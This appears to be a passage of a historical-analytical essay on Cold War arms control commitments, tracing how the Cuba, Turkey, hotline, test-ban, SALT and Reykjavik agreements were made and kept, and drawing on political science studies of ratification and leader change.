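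Putnam's two-level game describes this well. Turkey, the alliance and a fair part of Congress would have had to accept a public trade, so the Kennedys kept the trade secret from all of them. The secrecy made agreement possible overnight, but it also left Khrushchev with nothing to show his public or his generals in return for a withdrawal that looked like a defeat.

Secrecy may have been less essential to Kennedy than his brother suggested. In 1987 Rusk disclosed a fallback plan for U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, to propose a public trade if Khrushchev refused the private one. Kennedy never had to use the plan, and it isn't certain that he would have used it, since the story rests largely on Rusk's memory twenty-five years later.

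The secret promise was also fragile because only nine people knew about it. If Kennedy had died that winter, Johnson would have inherited a commitment he had never heard of, and the officials who knew about it would have had to persuade him, without any document, that it existed.

### Getting the weapons out of Cuba

Soviet crews dismantled the launch sites and loaded the missiles onto ships within about two weeks, and American vessels inspected the cargoes at sea. By 20 November Kennedy could announce that the number removed matched the number the Soviet Union had reported, which was close to the American estimate. The chain of command worked as the theory requires, in that Khrushchev gave an order and soldiers carried it out, but this was ordinary military command and not release authority.

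The inspection Khrushchev had promised never took place. The terms of 27 and 28 October called for United Nations observers in Cuba, but Castro would not let them in. Khrushchev sent his deputy prime minister, Anastas Mikoyan, to change Castro's mind. According to the National Security Archive (2012), Castro told Mikoyan that if Moscow found the Cuban position unreasonable, it should consider itself free of its obligations and Cuba would resist alone. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary Record of the 26th Meeting of the Executive Committee* records that in mid-November the presidential adviser John McCloy told ExComm that the Soviets "can't deliver" inspection on the ground because of Castro, and that the United States therefore could not give its assurance against invasion.

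This is a clear case of involuntary defection, because Khrushchev wanted to keep the promise and could not. The Americans recognised this, settled for aerial photography and gave a softer pledge not to invade. Kennedy wrote on 21 November that there need be no fear of invasion "while matters take their present favorable course" (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). A later White House memorandum, published by the Office of the Historian, described the understanding as implicit and never formally completed, though by then both sides had kept it for years. Castro's position in November 1962 was more like an AI company's than any Soviet general's was, because he controlled the territory where Khrushchev had to keep his promise, and Khrushchev could press him but not order him.

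A second dispute concerned about forty Il-28 bombers. The letters had referred to "offensive" weapons without listing them. Washington insisted that the Il-28 counted because it could carry a nuclear bomb, while Soviet negotiators replied that the plane was obsolete. Mikoyan had just assured the Cubans that Moscow would make no further concessions when Khrushchev decided to give up the bombers. Castro gave way, but refused to see Mikoyan for two days and ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft. On 20 November Khrushchev promised to remove the bombers within thirty days, and Kennedy lifted the quarantine. *JFK Soviet Bombers and Missiles Out of Cuba* records that by 12 December Kennedy's best judgement was that the missiles and planes had gone.

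### The warheads nobody had bargained over

The bargain did not cover the most dangerous weapons on the island. Soviet forces had 80 nuclear-armed cruise missiles for coastal defence, 12 warheads for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for the Il-28s. American intelligence never detected any of the nuclear warheads while they were in Cuba, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Khrushchev at first meant to leave the short-range weapons there and considered eventually handing the remaining equipment over to the Cubans.

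Mikoyan came to think this reckless as he observed Castro in person. The turning point was 20 November, when Castro told his representative at the United Nations to use the presence of the tactical weapons as leverage. Two days later Mikoyan told Castro that all of them would leave, falsely claiming that a Soviet law prohibited transferring nuclear weapons to other countries. Castro asked when Moscow intended to repeal the law.

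Sources differ on whose decision this was. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, Mikoyan acted on his own initiative. According to the account based on his family's papers, he put the idea to the Presidium before he spoke to Castro. In either version, an envoy at least four thousand miles from Moscow shaped the most important nuclear decision of that month. Soviet military documents show that the last warheads left Cuba on 1 December (National Security Archive, 2013).

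On 20 November the Soviet government told Washington that all nuclear weapons were already out of Cuba, and Kennedy repeated this at his news conference. The claim was false, and Kennedy had no way to check it. The warheads did leave within a fortnight, because Mikoyan and his colleagues did not trust Castro with them. If Castro had been easier to work with, the United States might have spent years beside a nuclear-armed Cuba while believing that Khrushchev had kept his word.

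### Getting the Jupiters out of Turkey

Kennedy's private promise was in one way harder to keep than Khrushchev's public one. The Jupiters were American missiles under American authority, but they stood on allied territory under signed agreements, and he had to remove them without admitting why. William Tyler, who headed the State Department's European bureau, argued in a paper on 9 November that phasing them out without the alliance's general agreement would expose the United States to a charge of breaking its word. Rusk, who knew about Kennedy's promise, let the paper go forward because it allowed for removal at a "later time".

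The administration presented the withdrawal as modernisation, with Polaris missiles on submarines in the Mediterranean replacing obsolete Jupiters on exposed sites. The Jupiters in Italy would also be removed so that the withdrawal from Turkey did not stand out. Italy agreed in January 1963 after Kennedy met its prime minister, Amintore Fanfani. Fanfani asked whether there had been a deal with Moscow, and Kennedy denied it.

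Turkey took longer because its foreign minister accepted the plan but said its generals had the final word. According to National Security Archive (2023), Washington made several concessions to win them over. It refused a request from Turkey's negotiators for Turkish crews on the Polaris submarines, but offered fighter-bombers ahead of schedule, a Polaris visit to the port of Izmir and a say in choosing targets. The White House also reversed planned cuts in military aid, and sent General Robert Wood to talk to the Turkish staff in March. Dismantling of the missiles began on 15 April, and McNamara (1963), in *Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, reported that the last one "came down yesterday", on 24 April.

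Inside the American government, officials carried out the president's order smoothly, though almost none of them knew the reason for it. McNamara put John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, in charge and told him not to ask why. Air Force leaders carried out the dismantling without knowing about the agreement. General Lauris Norstad, the outgoing commander in Europe, objected that it would weaken the nuclear force, but it went ahead. Nobody in Washington could give orders to the Turkish general staff, however, so the United States had to negotiate that part of the promise with its ally and offer inducements. It took about a month longer than the five months Robert Kennedy had mentioned to Dobrynin. The historian Philip Nash calls the exchange the first agreement under which both sides dismantled some of their working nuclear delivery systems.

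### What the leaders did not order

Three episodes on 27 October, the day of the second letter and the Dobrynin meeting, show how loosely the two leaders held their forces.

That morning a Soviet anti-aircraft missile destroyed an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Moscow had not ordered it. Two generals on the island, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, gave the order after failing to reach their commander, Pliyev, who had reportedly received conditional permission to use short-range nuclear weapons. The defence minister's reprimand was mild. Kennedy and his advisers had expected to bomb an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but Kennedy held back, against the wishes of his military advisers.

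Meanwhile another U-2 was flying from Alaska to the North Pole to collect radioactive debris from Soviet nuclear tests. Its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, could not take proper bearings from the stars because of the northern lights, and he flew into Soviet airspace over the far east of Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off to escort him home. Scott Sagan documented that, because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles that a pilot could have fired by himself. Khrushchev complained the next day that his forces might easily have taken the U-2 for a bomber, and Kennedy apologised for the navigational error.

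The third episode involved four Soviet diesel submarines that had sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. The captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, according to National Security Archive (2012). Washington had told the Soviet Foreign Ministry that US ships would drop small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface. The captains later said the message never reached them.

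On the night of 27 October American destroyers forced one of these submarines, B-59, to the surface with its batteries flat. Accounts of what happened next disagree. Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to assemble the nuclear torpedo. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine, said that Savitsky climbed out into searchlights and gunfire from aircraft, thought war had begun, and called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo. In Ketov's account, a signals officer was blocking the stairway down, which gave Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, time to see that the Americans were signalling and to calm Savitsky before the order went further. Arkhipov's only known public statement, translated in National Security Archive (2022), describes the lights and the shooting but avoids the subject of a nuclear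 launch, saying only that a commander might have dived by instinct and assumed he was at war. Of these witnesses only Arkhipov was on the conning tower, so the famous version is partly second-hand.

These episodes rule out a strong version of the first premise, because neither leader could be sure that day that nothing would happen unless he ordered it. At sea, only the people aboard B-59 could have stopped a launch, since its torpedo had no lock that needed a code from Moscow. But the episodes don't show that a subordinate defied an order about a nuclear weapon. The generals in Cuba fired a conventional missile, Maultsby had lost his way, and Savitsky, if Ketov is right, was about to act on instructions he thought applied.

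They also change the explanation for the settlement's speed. The record for 27 October suggests that the leaders moved fast partly because they were not confident of delivering what they promised, rather than because they had firm command. Robert Kennedy opened with the lost U-2 and repeatedly returned to the lack of time. He may have exaggerated the generals' eagerness, since a negotiator gains by claiming that others on his side are more aggressive. Mikoyan told the Cubans that Moscow had not consulted them because there was no time and an invasion seemed close.

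### The hotline

In his broadcast acceptance, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev also proposed further talks on banning nuclear weapons. The first agreement to follow dealt with slow communication between the two governments. A Soviet messenger had handed the letter of 26 October to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time, 9:43 a.m. in Washington, but its text only began to reach the State Department at about six that evening. Dobrynin later recalled that his embassy sent its coded cables by calling Western Union, which dispatched a messenger on a bicycle.

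At the disarmament talks in Geneva on 12 December 1962, the United States proposed a direct link. The Soviet Union accepted the idea the following April. Negotiators signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963 that took effect at once and provided for a teleprinter cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as a backup. The line opened on 30 August.

Kennedy needed no vote in the Senate for this, and neither side gave up a weapon. It depended on central command in a different sense from the other agreements. A direct line is worth having only if the person at each end can stop what his own forces are doing. After B-59, both governments had reason to want that control to be tighter. (The public did not yet know about the submarine, and Washington did not know about its torpedo.)

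### Five years and ten days

The test ban took longest and shows most clearly the limits of command over weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a treaty to end all nuclear tests since October 1958. Each leader could order his own country's tests to stop, and all three countries had stopped testing from late 1958 until 1961. The hard part was checking compliance, because although instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, a small underground test looked much like an earthquake. The American government therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies.

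The argument came to center on how many inspections a year the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. The United States had wanted up to twenty in 1961 but had come down to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev, who had withdrawn an earlier offer of three, renewed it in December 1962 and would go no higher. The sides also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search and who would lead them, so a compromise at five might not have produced a treaty.

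Both men also had to bargain at home. Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins in April 1963 that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to accept three inspections because he understood that Kennedy would settle for three. He said the American demand for more had made him look foolish and that he could not go back to his colleagues. Kennedy doubted that two-thirds of the Senate would accept even seven. This is a useful test case for the argument because two leaders with full authority over their own weapons both said they wanted a comprehensive ban and could not get one.

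They succeeded by dropping the part that needed inspectors. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said in a speech in East Berlin that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had done so again in 1961 and 1962. The ban could now go ahead because each side could check it from outside the other's territory, using air samples of the kind that Maultsby's U-2 had gone to collect. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July, with Averell Harriman leading the American team and Khrushchev attending the first session. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July.

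Then Kennedy had to get it through the Senate, and for that he needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff. As commander in chief he could order them to stop testing. He couldn't order them to tell senators that stopping was wise, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, testified that he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already signed it. The chiefs gave their support on four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

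- an energetic programme of underground tests;
- well-funded weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists;
- facilities ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
- better means of detecting Soviet violations.

In September 1963 Kennedy gave Senate leaders written assurances on all four. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, fourteen more than it needed, and the treaty came into force on 10 October.

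Kennedy made large concessions to secure the treaty. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the decades after it than before, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Still, the three original parties kept the central promise. When a Soviet cratering explosion in January 1965 sent debris across the Soviet border, which the treaty forbade, Washington protested but did not withdraw. The commitment lasted partly because Kennedy's concessions had won over the people best placed to undo it.

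### Parallel cuts in April 1964

Johnson became president when Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963. In his State of the Union address on 8 January 1964, he announced cuts in enriched uranium production and the closure of four plutonium reactors, and called on America's adversaries to do the same. After exchanging private messages, Johnson and Khrushchev both announced limits on production on 20 April. Johnson promised further cuts over four years. Together with the earlier ones, these would lower plutonium output by 20% and enriched uranium output by 40%. Khrushchev said he would stop building two large plutonium reactors and substantially reduce production of uranium-235 for weapons over several years. Britain made its own announcement the next day.

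The exchange involved no treaty, inspections or legislative vote. Johnson gave up little, because the United States already had more fissile material than its planners thought it needed. Private companies such as General Electric and DuPont had operated the American reactors, but the government owned the plants and was the only buyer of what they made for weapons. A president could close a plant by instructing the Atomic Energy Commission, and no company had a rival product to protect. The Soviet half was much harder to observe, and Khrushchev, who had promised it, lost office in October 1964.

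### How long each promise took

The table counts days from the first offer. For the test ban that starting point is a matter of choice, so it gives two.

| Commitment | First offer | Leaders' agreement | Legal force | Completed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet weapons out of Cuba | 26 October 1962 | 2 days | Never | Last warheads 36 days; bombers within 47 days; inspection never |
| Jupiters out of Turkey | 27 October 1962 | 1 day | Never, between Washington and Moscow | 179 days |
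| Hotline | 12 December 1962 | 190 days | 190 days | 261 days |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, from Khrushchev's Berlin speech | 2 July 1963 | 23 days | 100 days | No end date |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, from Eisenhower's offer | 13 April 1959 | 4 years 3 months | 4 years 6 months | No end date |
| Fissile-material cuts | 8 January 1964 | 103 days | Never | American cuts planned over four years; Soviet cuts unverified |

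American presidents had the same authority to order or withhold a nuclear strike in every row of the table, yet the first interval ranges from one day to more than four years. Fear of immediate war explains the two shortest intervals better than the chain of command does. The hotline was the least demanding of these commitments, but it still took six months, at a time when war did not seem imminent.

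Concentrated power helped in October 1962 in that Kennedy could make a promise known to only nine Americans and have the Pentagon carry it out without asking why. He relied on his control of diplomacy and military deployments, which he would also have needed to trade away a non-nuclear installation such as a radar station.

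## Changes of leader and Senate resistance, 1964 to 1980

In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues called him back from a holiday on the Black Sea to a meeting of the party Presidium. For two days they attacked his record, including his conduct over Cuba. His control of the Soviet nuclear arsenal did not protect him, and on 14 October the party's Central Committee accepted what it called his request to retire. Leonid Brezhnev took over the party and Alexei Kosygin the government.

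Khrushchev's promises to the Americans outlasted his rule. The new leaders stayed in the test ban treaty, and Kosygin used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. They also kept nuclear missiles out of Cuba. When American reconnaissance found signs of a Soviet submarine base there in 1970, President Richard Nixon's government invoked the understanding of 1962, and Moscow reaffirmed it and abandoned the base. Outsiders could not tell whether Brezhnev honoured the 1964 pledge to produce less bomb material.

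This only weakly supports the premise that the promises held, because Khrushchev had promised little that restricted what his successors wanted to do. They wanted a missile force to match the American one, and they increased the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles from about 200 in 1964 to about 1,500 in 1972. Agreements to limit that force took much longer.

### The same authority, different results

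Presidents Johnson, Nixon, Ford and Carter all had sole authority to order a nuclear strike. Johnson proposed talks on limiting missile defences in January 1967, and the resulting agreements came in May 1972. Ford and Brezhnev settled the main numbers of the next agreement in two days in November 1974. Their governments took another four years and seven months to turn those numbers into a treaty, which never came into force.

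As in Kennedy's time, the president's authority over nuclear weapons stayed the same, so it cannot explain why results differed. It may still have been necessary for an agreement, since no president without it tried to negotiate one.

The Soviet side is a less clear test because political power there did change. For some years after 1964, Brezhnev, Kosygin and others led collectively. When Johnson pressed Kosygin to limit missile defences at a meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin rejected the idea, and he could hardly have accepted it without his colleagues' agreement. Dispersed power in Moscow may therefore explain some of the delay in the late 1960s, but that would support a claim about political authority rather than release authority.

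### Nixon's two channels

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Johnson had meant to start them a year earlier, but dropped the plan when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. Gerard Smith led the American delegation. Meanwhile Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was meeting Ambassador Dobrynin privately in Washington, and Smith did not know what they said about his negotiation.

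The Soviet government wanted to limit only defences against missiles, while the American government wanted to limit offensive missiles too. Kissinger and Dobrynin broke the deadlock through their private channel by agreeing to combine a treaty on defences with a partial freeze on offensive weapons. The two governments announced the compromise on 20 May 1971, and Smith heard about it just before the public did. But Kissinger had mistakenly let Dobrynin think that the freeze could leave out missiles on submarines, and American negotiators spent much of the following year getting them back in.

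Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two defensive sites. The Interim Agreement, often called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054, although the Americans were ahead in putting several warheads on one missile.

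Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state and the leading hawk in either party, objected to the unequal numbers. The White House backed his amendment calling for equality in any later agreement, and Jackson accepted Nixon's promise to correct the imbalance next time. Nixon got his approval quickly but left the problem of unequal numbers to his successors.

### Two days in Vladivostok

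Ford and Brezhnev met Jackson's condition at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country would be allowed 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. To reach the agreement, Brezhnev dropped a long-standing demand that the count include American aircraft based near Soviet territory. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, objected by telephone from Moscow. Soviet diplomats later recalled that the two men shouted at each other, and that Grechko gave way after Brezhnev offered to break off the meeting and take the question to the Politburo.

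As general secretary, Brezhnev could overrule his defence minister, but colleagues who lost patience with him could remove him, as he had helped to remove Khrushchev in 1964. He used up some of his standing at home to secure the limits agreed at Vladivostok in 1974. The negotiators then disagreed about a Soviet bomber and American cruise missiles, and Ford, facing a challenge from Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, set the talks aside in 1976. In March 1977 the new president, Jimmy Carter, proposed much deeper cuts than Ford had agreed, and Brezhnev rejected them within days. He and Carter finally signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, with limits close to those agreed at Vladivostok.

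### What the Senate charged

The Senate easily approved Nixon's agreements but never voted on Carter's treaty. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains the difference with a model of how senators judge a treaty when the president knows more about it than they do.

In the model a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share *n*. A politician's payoff is

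(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *n*).

The first part is what remains for other uses. The second is the country's share of an international prize, multiplied by *g*, the weight this politician gives the prize, which is high for hawks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country spends 0.3 and the rival 0.2. A hawk with a *g* of 1.25 is content with 0.3. He would cut to about 0.25 if the rival halved its spending, but would not cut at all if he expected it to cheat. A dove with a *g* of 0.8 would like to cut to 0.2 even if the rival cuts nothing. A senator can therefore infer from the hawk's signing a treaty that he expects the rival to comply, but can infer nothing from the dove's signing the same treaty, because the dove would have signed it whether or not he expected compliance.

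A dovish president can get around this by winning over a senator who has the same information and is known to be hard to please. That senator can demand something in return for his endorsement, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. This extra spending is the "ratification premium" of the title.

Nixon conceded little to win support for the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement. The Joint Chiefs and the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber in return for their support, but Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do anyway" what they wanted. Nixon had asked Congress for Trident money before he went to Moscow. Although Democrats held the Senate by 55 seats to 45, senators approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Nixon submitted the Interim Agreement to both houses as an executive agreement, one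 of the options allowed by the 1961 law on arms limits. The Senate approved it by 88 to 2 and the House by 329 to 7.

Before Carter asked the Senate to approve SALT II, he had cancelled the B-1 bomber and spoken in his inaugural address of eliminating all nuclear weapons. Two days after the 1978 elections, Madeleine Albright, a White House aide, calculated that he needed to keep every vote he had and win 20 of 24 undecided senators. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The Republican leader, Howard Baker, who was planning to run for president, also came out against it. That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence. He wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, rather than the 3% Carter had requested. Three senators on the other side of the debate had already written to Carter in March, urging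 him not to build up arms that the treaty didn't cover. Carter resisted Nunn's demand through the summer and partly gave way in October. On 12 December 1979 he announced an increase of around 4%. Five days later Nunn and eighteen colleagues wrote that American military power was still slipping.

By then events were making approval harder. In August a dispute inside the government over a Soviet brigade in Cuba, a remnant of the forces of 1962, had become public, and the hearings stalled. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in November by 9 votes to 6. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, and in January Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in middle or late August. No one can check that, and the committee's vote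 fell short of the two-thirds majority required in the full Senate.

A later pair of treaties followed the same pattern. George W. Bush negotiated the Moscow Treaty of 2002 in five months. It cut deployed warheads but had weak provisions for checking compliance, and the Senate approved it by 95 to 0. Barack Obama's New START had similar limits and a new inspection system. Kreps and colleagues report that Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons in order to win the Senate's approval, and the treaty passed by 71 to 26 in 2010.

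The comparison is persuasive about what each president had to concede to win Senate approval, but less so about why. Nixon sought approval while relations with Moscow were improving, whereas Carter sought it as they were collapsing. Nunn doesn't fit the model neatly either, since the left-right scale the study uses to measure hawkishness puts him slightly to the left of the senator whose vote would have been decisive. Ford is also an awkward case. In 1972 Nixon's aide Alexander Haig had remarked that the Republican right, however unhappy, had "nowhere else to go". By 1976 it could back Reagan, and Ford, though a Republican, did not dare to complete a nearly finished agreement.

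### Hawks, doves and voters

The saying that only Nixon could go to China, which followed his 1972 visit, rests on the same reasoning, applied to the public. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, modelled two states that at first don't know what the other wants and have two periods to learn whether they can cooperate. He also noted that a hawk who turns to diplomacy moves towards the political centre, which may win him votes.

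Mattes and Weeks tested the idea with an experiment in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). In the spring of 2017, they asked 1,200 American adults about an imaginary president in 2027 and a dispute with China in the Arctic, as they describe in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020). They randomly described the president as a hawk or a dove and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that he withdrew troops and cancelled exercises, and the other half read that he changed nothing.

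Withdrawal raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35.4 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12. The gap remained after respondents learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage, respondents punished both presidents, but the dove more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval and the dove still lost some. A further survey of 1,455 people in November 2019 varied whether the foreign leader was a hawk or a dove. Respondents liked reconciliation less when he was a hawk because they doubted he would keep his side of the bargain.

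Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the experiment is good evidence that a leader's reputation changes how Americans judge a concession. It is weaker evidence of whether an arms treaty will pass. Pulling troops out of the Arctic is easier to picture than a limit on launchers, and the public barely follows such limits. In a December 2010 poll that Kreps and colleagues quote, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START, days before the Senate voted on it. In 1979, by contrast, Carter had to deal with a few dozen senators who had read a great deal about his treaty.

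The public matters even less in an autocracy. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, observes that most rivalries involve at least one leader whom voters cannot remove. He argues that such a leader does not need to persuade voters, so a dove can act on his preferences, and foreign governments like dealing with him because he is eager. The best pairing should then be a hawk in the democracy and a dove in the autocracy. Goldfien supports this with two case studies, Reagan with Gorbachev and Menachem Begin of Israel with Anwar Sadat of Egypt.

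Both cases have the favoured pairing and both ended in agreement, so they can't show that other pairings would have done worse (the oxygen problem). They do help to eliminate other explanations, since the two rivalries differed in geography, territorial disputes and the balance of power. The evidence from the 1970s is mixed. As Goldfien would expect, Nixon and Brezhnev succeeded, while Carter and Brezhnev signed a treaty that failed in Washington. At Vladivostok, however, the resistance came from Moscow. Goldfien argues that senior figures in an autocracy know too much about foreign affairs for a leader's hawkish reputation to sway them. Grechko certainly knew the subject, but he still obstructed Brezhnev because he disagreed with him.

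Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that doves can also have an advantage in negotiations, because an adversary will concede more to a dove who faces hawkish opponents at home, to keep the dove in office. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, ten months before an American election, is hard to reconcile with this argument, which implies that Brezhnev should have avoided damaging Carter.

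### New leaders and old alliances

Elections and coups bring in leaders who did not make their country's existing promises. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, examined whether such leaders keep them, using two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001. When a new leader relied on different groups in society from his predecessor, the change affected whether non-democracies' alliances ended before their scheduled date, but had no effect in democracies. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extend the argument to foreign policy in general. They argue that democratic rules for choosing leaders and making policy give a new leader less reason and less opportunity to change course.

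Leeds and Savun's *Terminating Alliances* (2007), an earlier study of alliances formed between 1816 and 1989, also found that democracies were less likely to break an alliance in violation of its terms. It found that opportunistic breaches became more likely when power shifted or a member's political institutions changed, which agrees with Fearon's account of why bargains fail.

The two changes of leader that matter most here fit these findings, though two cases are a weak test. Brezhnev rose through the same party machine as Khrushchev, so his takeover would probably not count as a change in the leader's base of support, and the old commitments continued. Reagan's base differed greatly from Carter's, and he kept to SALT II for more than five years.

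Alliance data is also an imperfect guide to arms control. Allies usually share an enemy, while parties to an arms agreement are enemies themselves. Violations of an arms agreement can also be harder to detect, because a rival can build missiles in secret but an ally's failure to join a war is public. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments about 75% of the time. But governments choose which alliances to join, so most of these were promises that leaders expected to keep when they made them. States may keep promises made under threat less often.

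*Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) finds that a rivalry becomes much more likely to end when one side's leadership comes to depend on different supporters. So although new leaders might drop an old promise, they may also be more willing to make a new one.

### Whether a hard ratification makes a safer promise

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures make international promises more reliable. When legislators take part, foreign governments learn what a country is prepared to carry out, and the executive finds it harder to back out later. On this view, the Senate was doing its job when it resisted Carter on SALT II, because it warned Moscow that American support for the treaty was thin.

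The arms agreements of the 1970s give her argument limited support.

| Agreement | Signed | Approval in Congress | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Senate, 88–2, in 1972 | Lasted 30 years; Moscow admitted in 1989 that one of its radars broke the treaty; the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Interim Agreement (SALT I) | 1972 | Both houses in 1972 | Ran its five years; both sides then kept to its limits voluntarily |
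| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Senate, 98–0, in 1990 | Both sides said from 1976 that they would respect its limit on the size of underground tests |
| SALT II | 1979 | None | Both sides largely observed its limits until 1986 |

SALT II is the hardest case for Martin. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" when he ran against Carter, but in May 1982 he announced that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he decided to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not take the country over the limit. He accused Moscow of several violations, gave up the policy in May 1986, and let the United States exceed a limit that November by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. Even if the Senate had approved the treaty, it would have expired at the end of 1985, slightly before Reagan gave up the political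 commitment.

Both governments had practical reasons to behave this way. American planners feared that without limits the Soviet Union would load more warheads onto its large missiles, and each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. Those reasons would have applied with or without a Senate vote. The Senate's 88 to 2 vote for the ABM Treaty did not stop a later president, George W. Bush, from withdrawing with six months' notice and without seeking its approval.

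But the United States did lose a Soviet arms cut by not ratifying SALT II. The treaty required both countries to come down to 2,250 missiles and bombers by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 when Brezhnev signed. Since the treaty was not in force, he and his successors never made the cut of about 250.

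## Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush, 1985 to 1991

In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered not to send new medium-range missiles to Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The main Soviet missile was the SS-20, which was mobile, carried three warheads and could reach any capital in Western Europe. The Soviet Union rejected this "zero option" and left the negotiations two years later, when the American missiles began to arrive. Brezhnev had died by then, and his two successors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, each died after little more than a year in office. Reagan had sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons throughout, but he reached no agreement to cut them with any of the three Soviet leaders.

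Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985 and met Reagan in Geneva that November. They endorsed the idea of halving long-range nuclear weapons but left the terms to their negotiators. On the last night George Shultz, the secretary of state, told them that the Soviet delegation was refusing to agree on certain points. Gorbachev left the room and resolved the dispute in fifteen minutes. A year later, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he reminded Reagan of this and suggested that he do the same with his own officials.

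### Reykjavik, session by session

Gorbachev asked for that second meeting in a letter of 15 September 1986 that proposed Iceland or London. Documents from the National Security Archive show that the Politburo discussed the meeting on 22 September and went over the final proposals on 8 October. According to the historian David Holloway, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary responsible for the weapons industry were among those who signed one preparatory paper. Shultz told Reagan to expect groundwork for a later summit. So Gorbachev arrived with a package that his main institutions had seen, and Reagan had to answer it on the spot.

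On the morning of Saturday 11 October, Gorbachev presented the package. Both sides would halve their strategic (long-range) arms, including the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried Washington. Both would remove all medium-range missiles from Europe, and he would stop insisting that British and French weapons be counted. For at least ten years, neither side would leave the ABM Treaty and both would test space-based missile defences only in laboratories. He also wanted talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, and he accepted on-site inspection. According to the National Security Archive record, Reagan called the offer encouraging but objected that it left SS-20 missiles in Asia, which could be moved west. He also resisted the limit on testing missile defences, which threatened the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his programme to build a shield against ballistic missiles.

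Reagan read out a reply between 3:30 and 5:40 that afternoon. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he proposed ceilings of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Each country could also keep 100 medium-range warheads in Europe and 100 elsewhere. He offered to share missile defences with the Soviet Union once both sides were giving up ballistic missiles. Gorbachev handed him a sheet of figures on the two arsenals and proposed cutting every type of weapon in half. Reagan found this interesting but admitted he didn't know all the numbers and asked for the experts to look at it. Gorbachev said it was not a matter for experts, who had been serving the same porridge for years.

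Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, led a ten-hour overnight session in which the experts agreed on the outline of a 50% cut in strategic arms.

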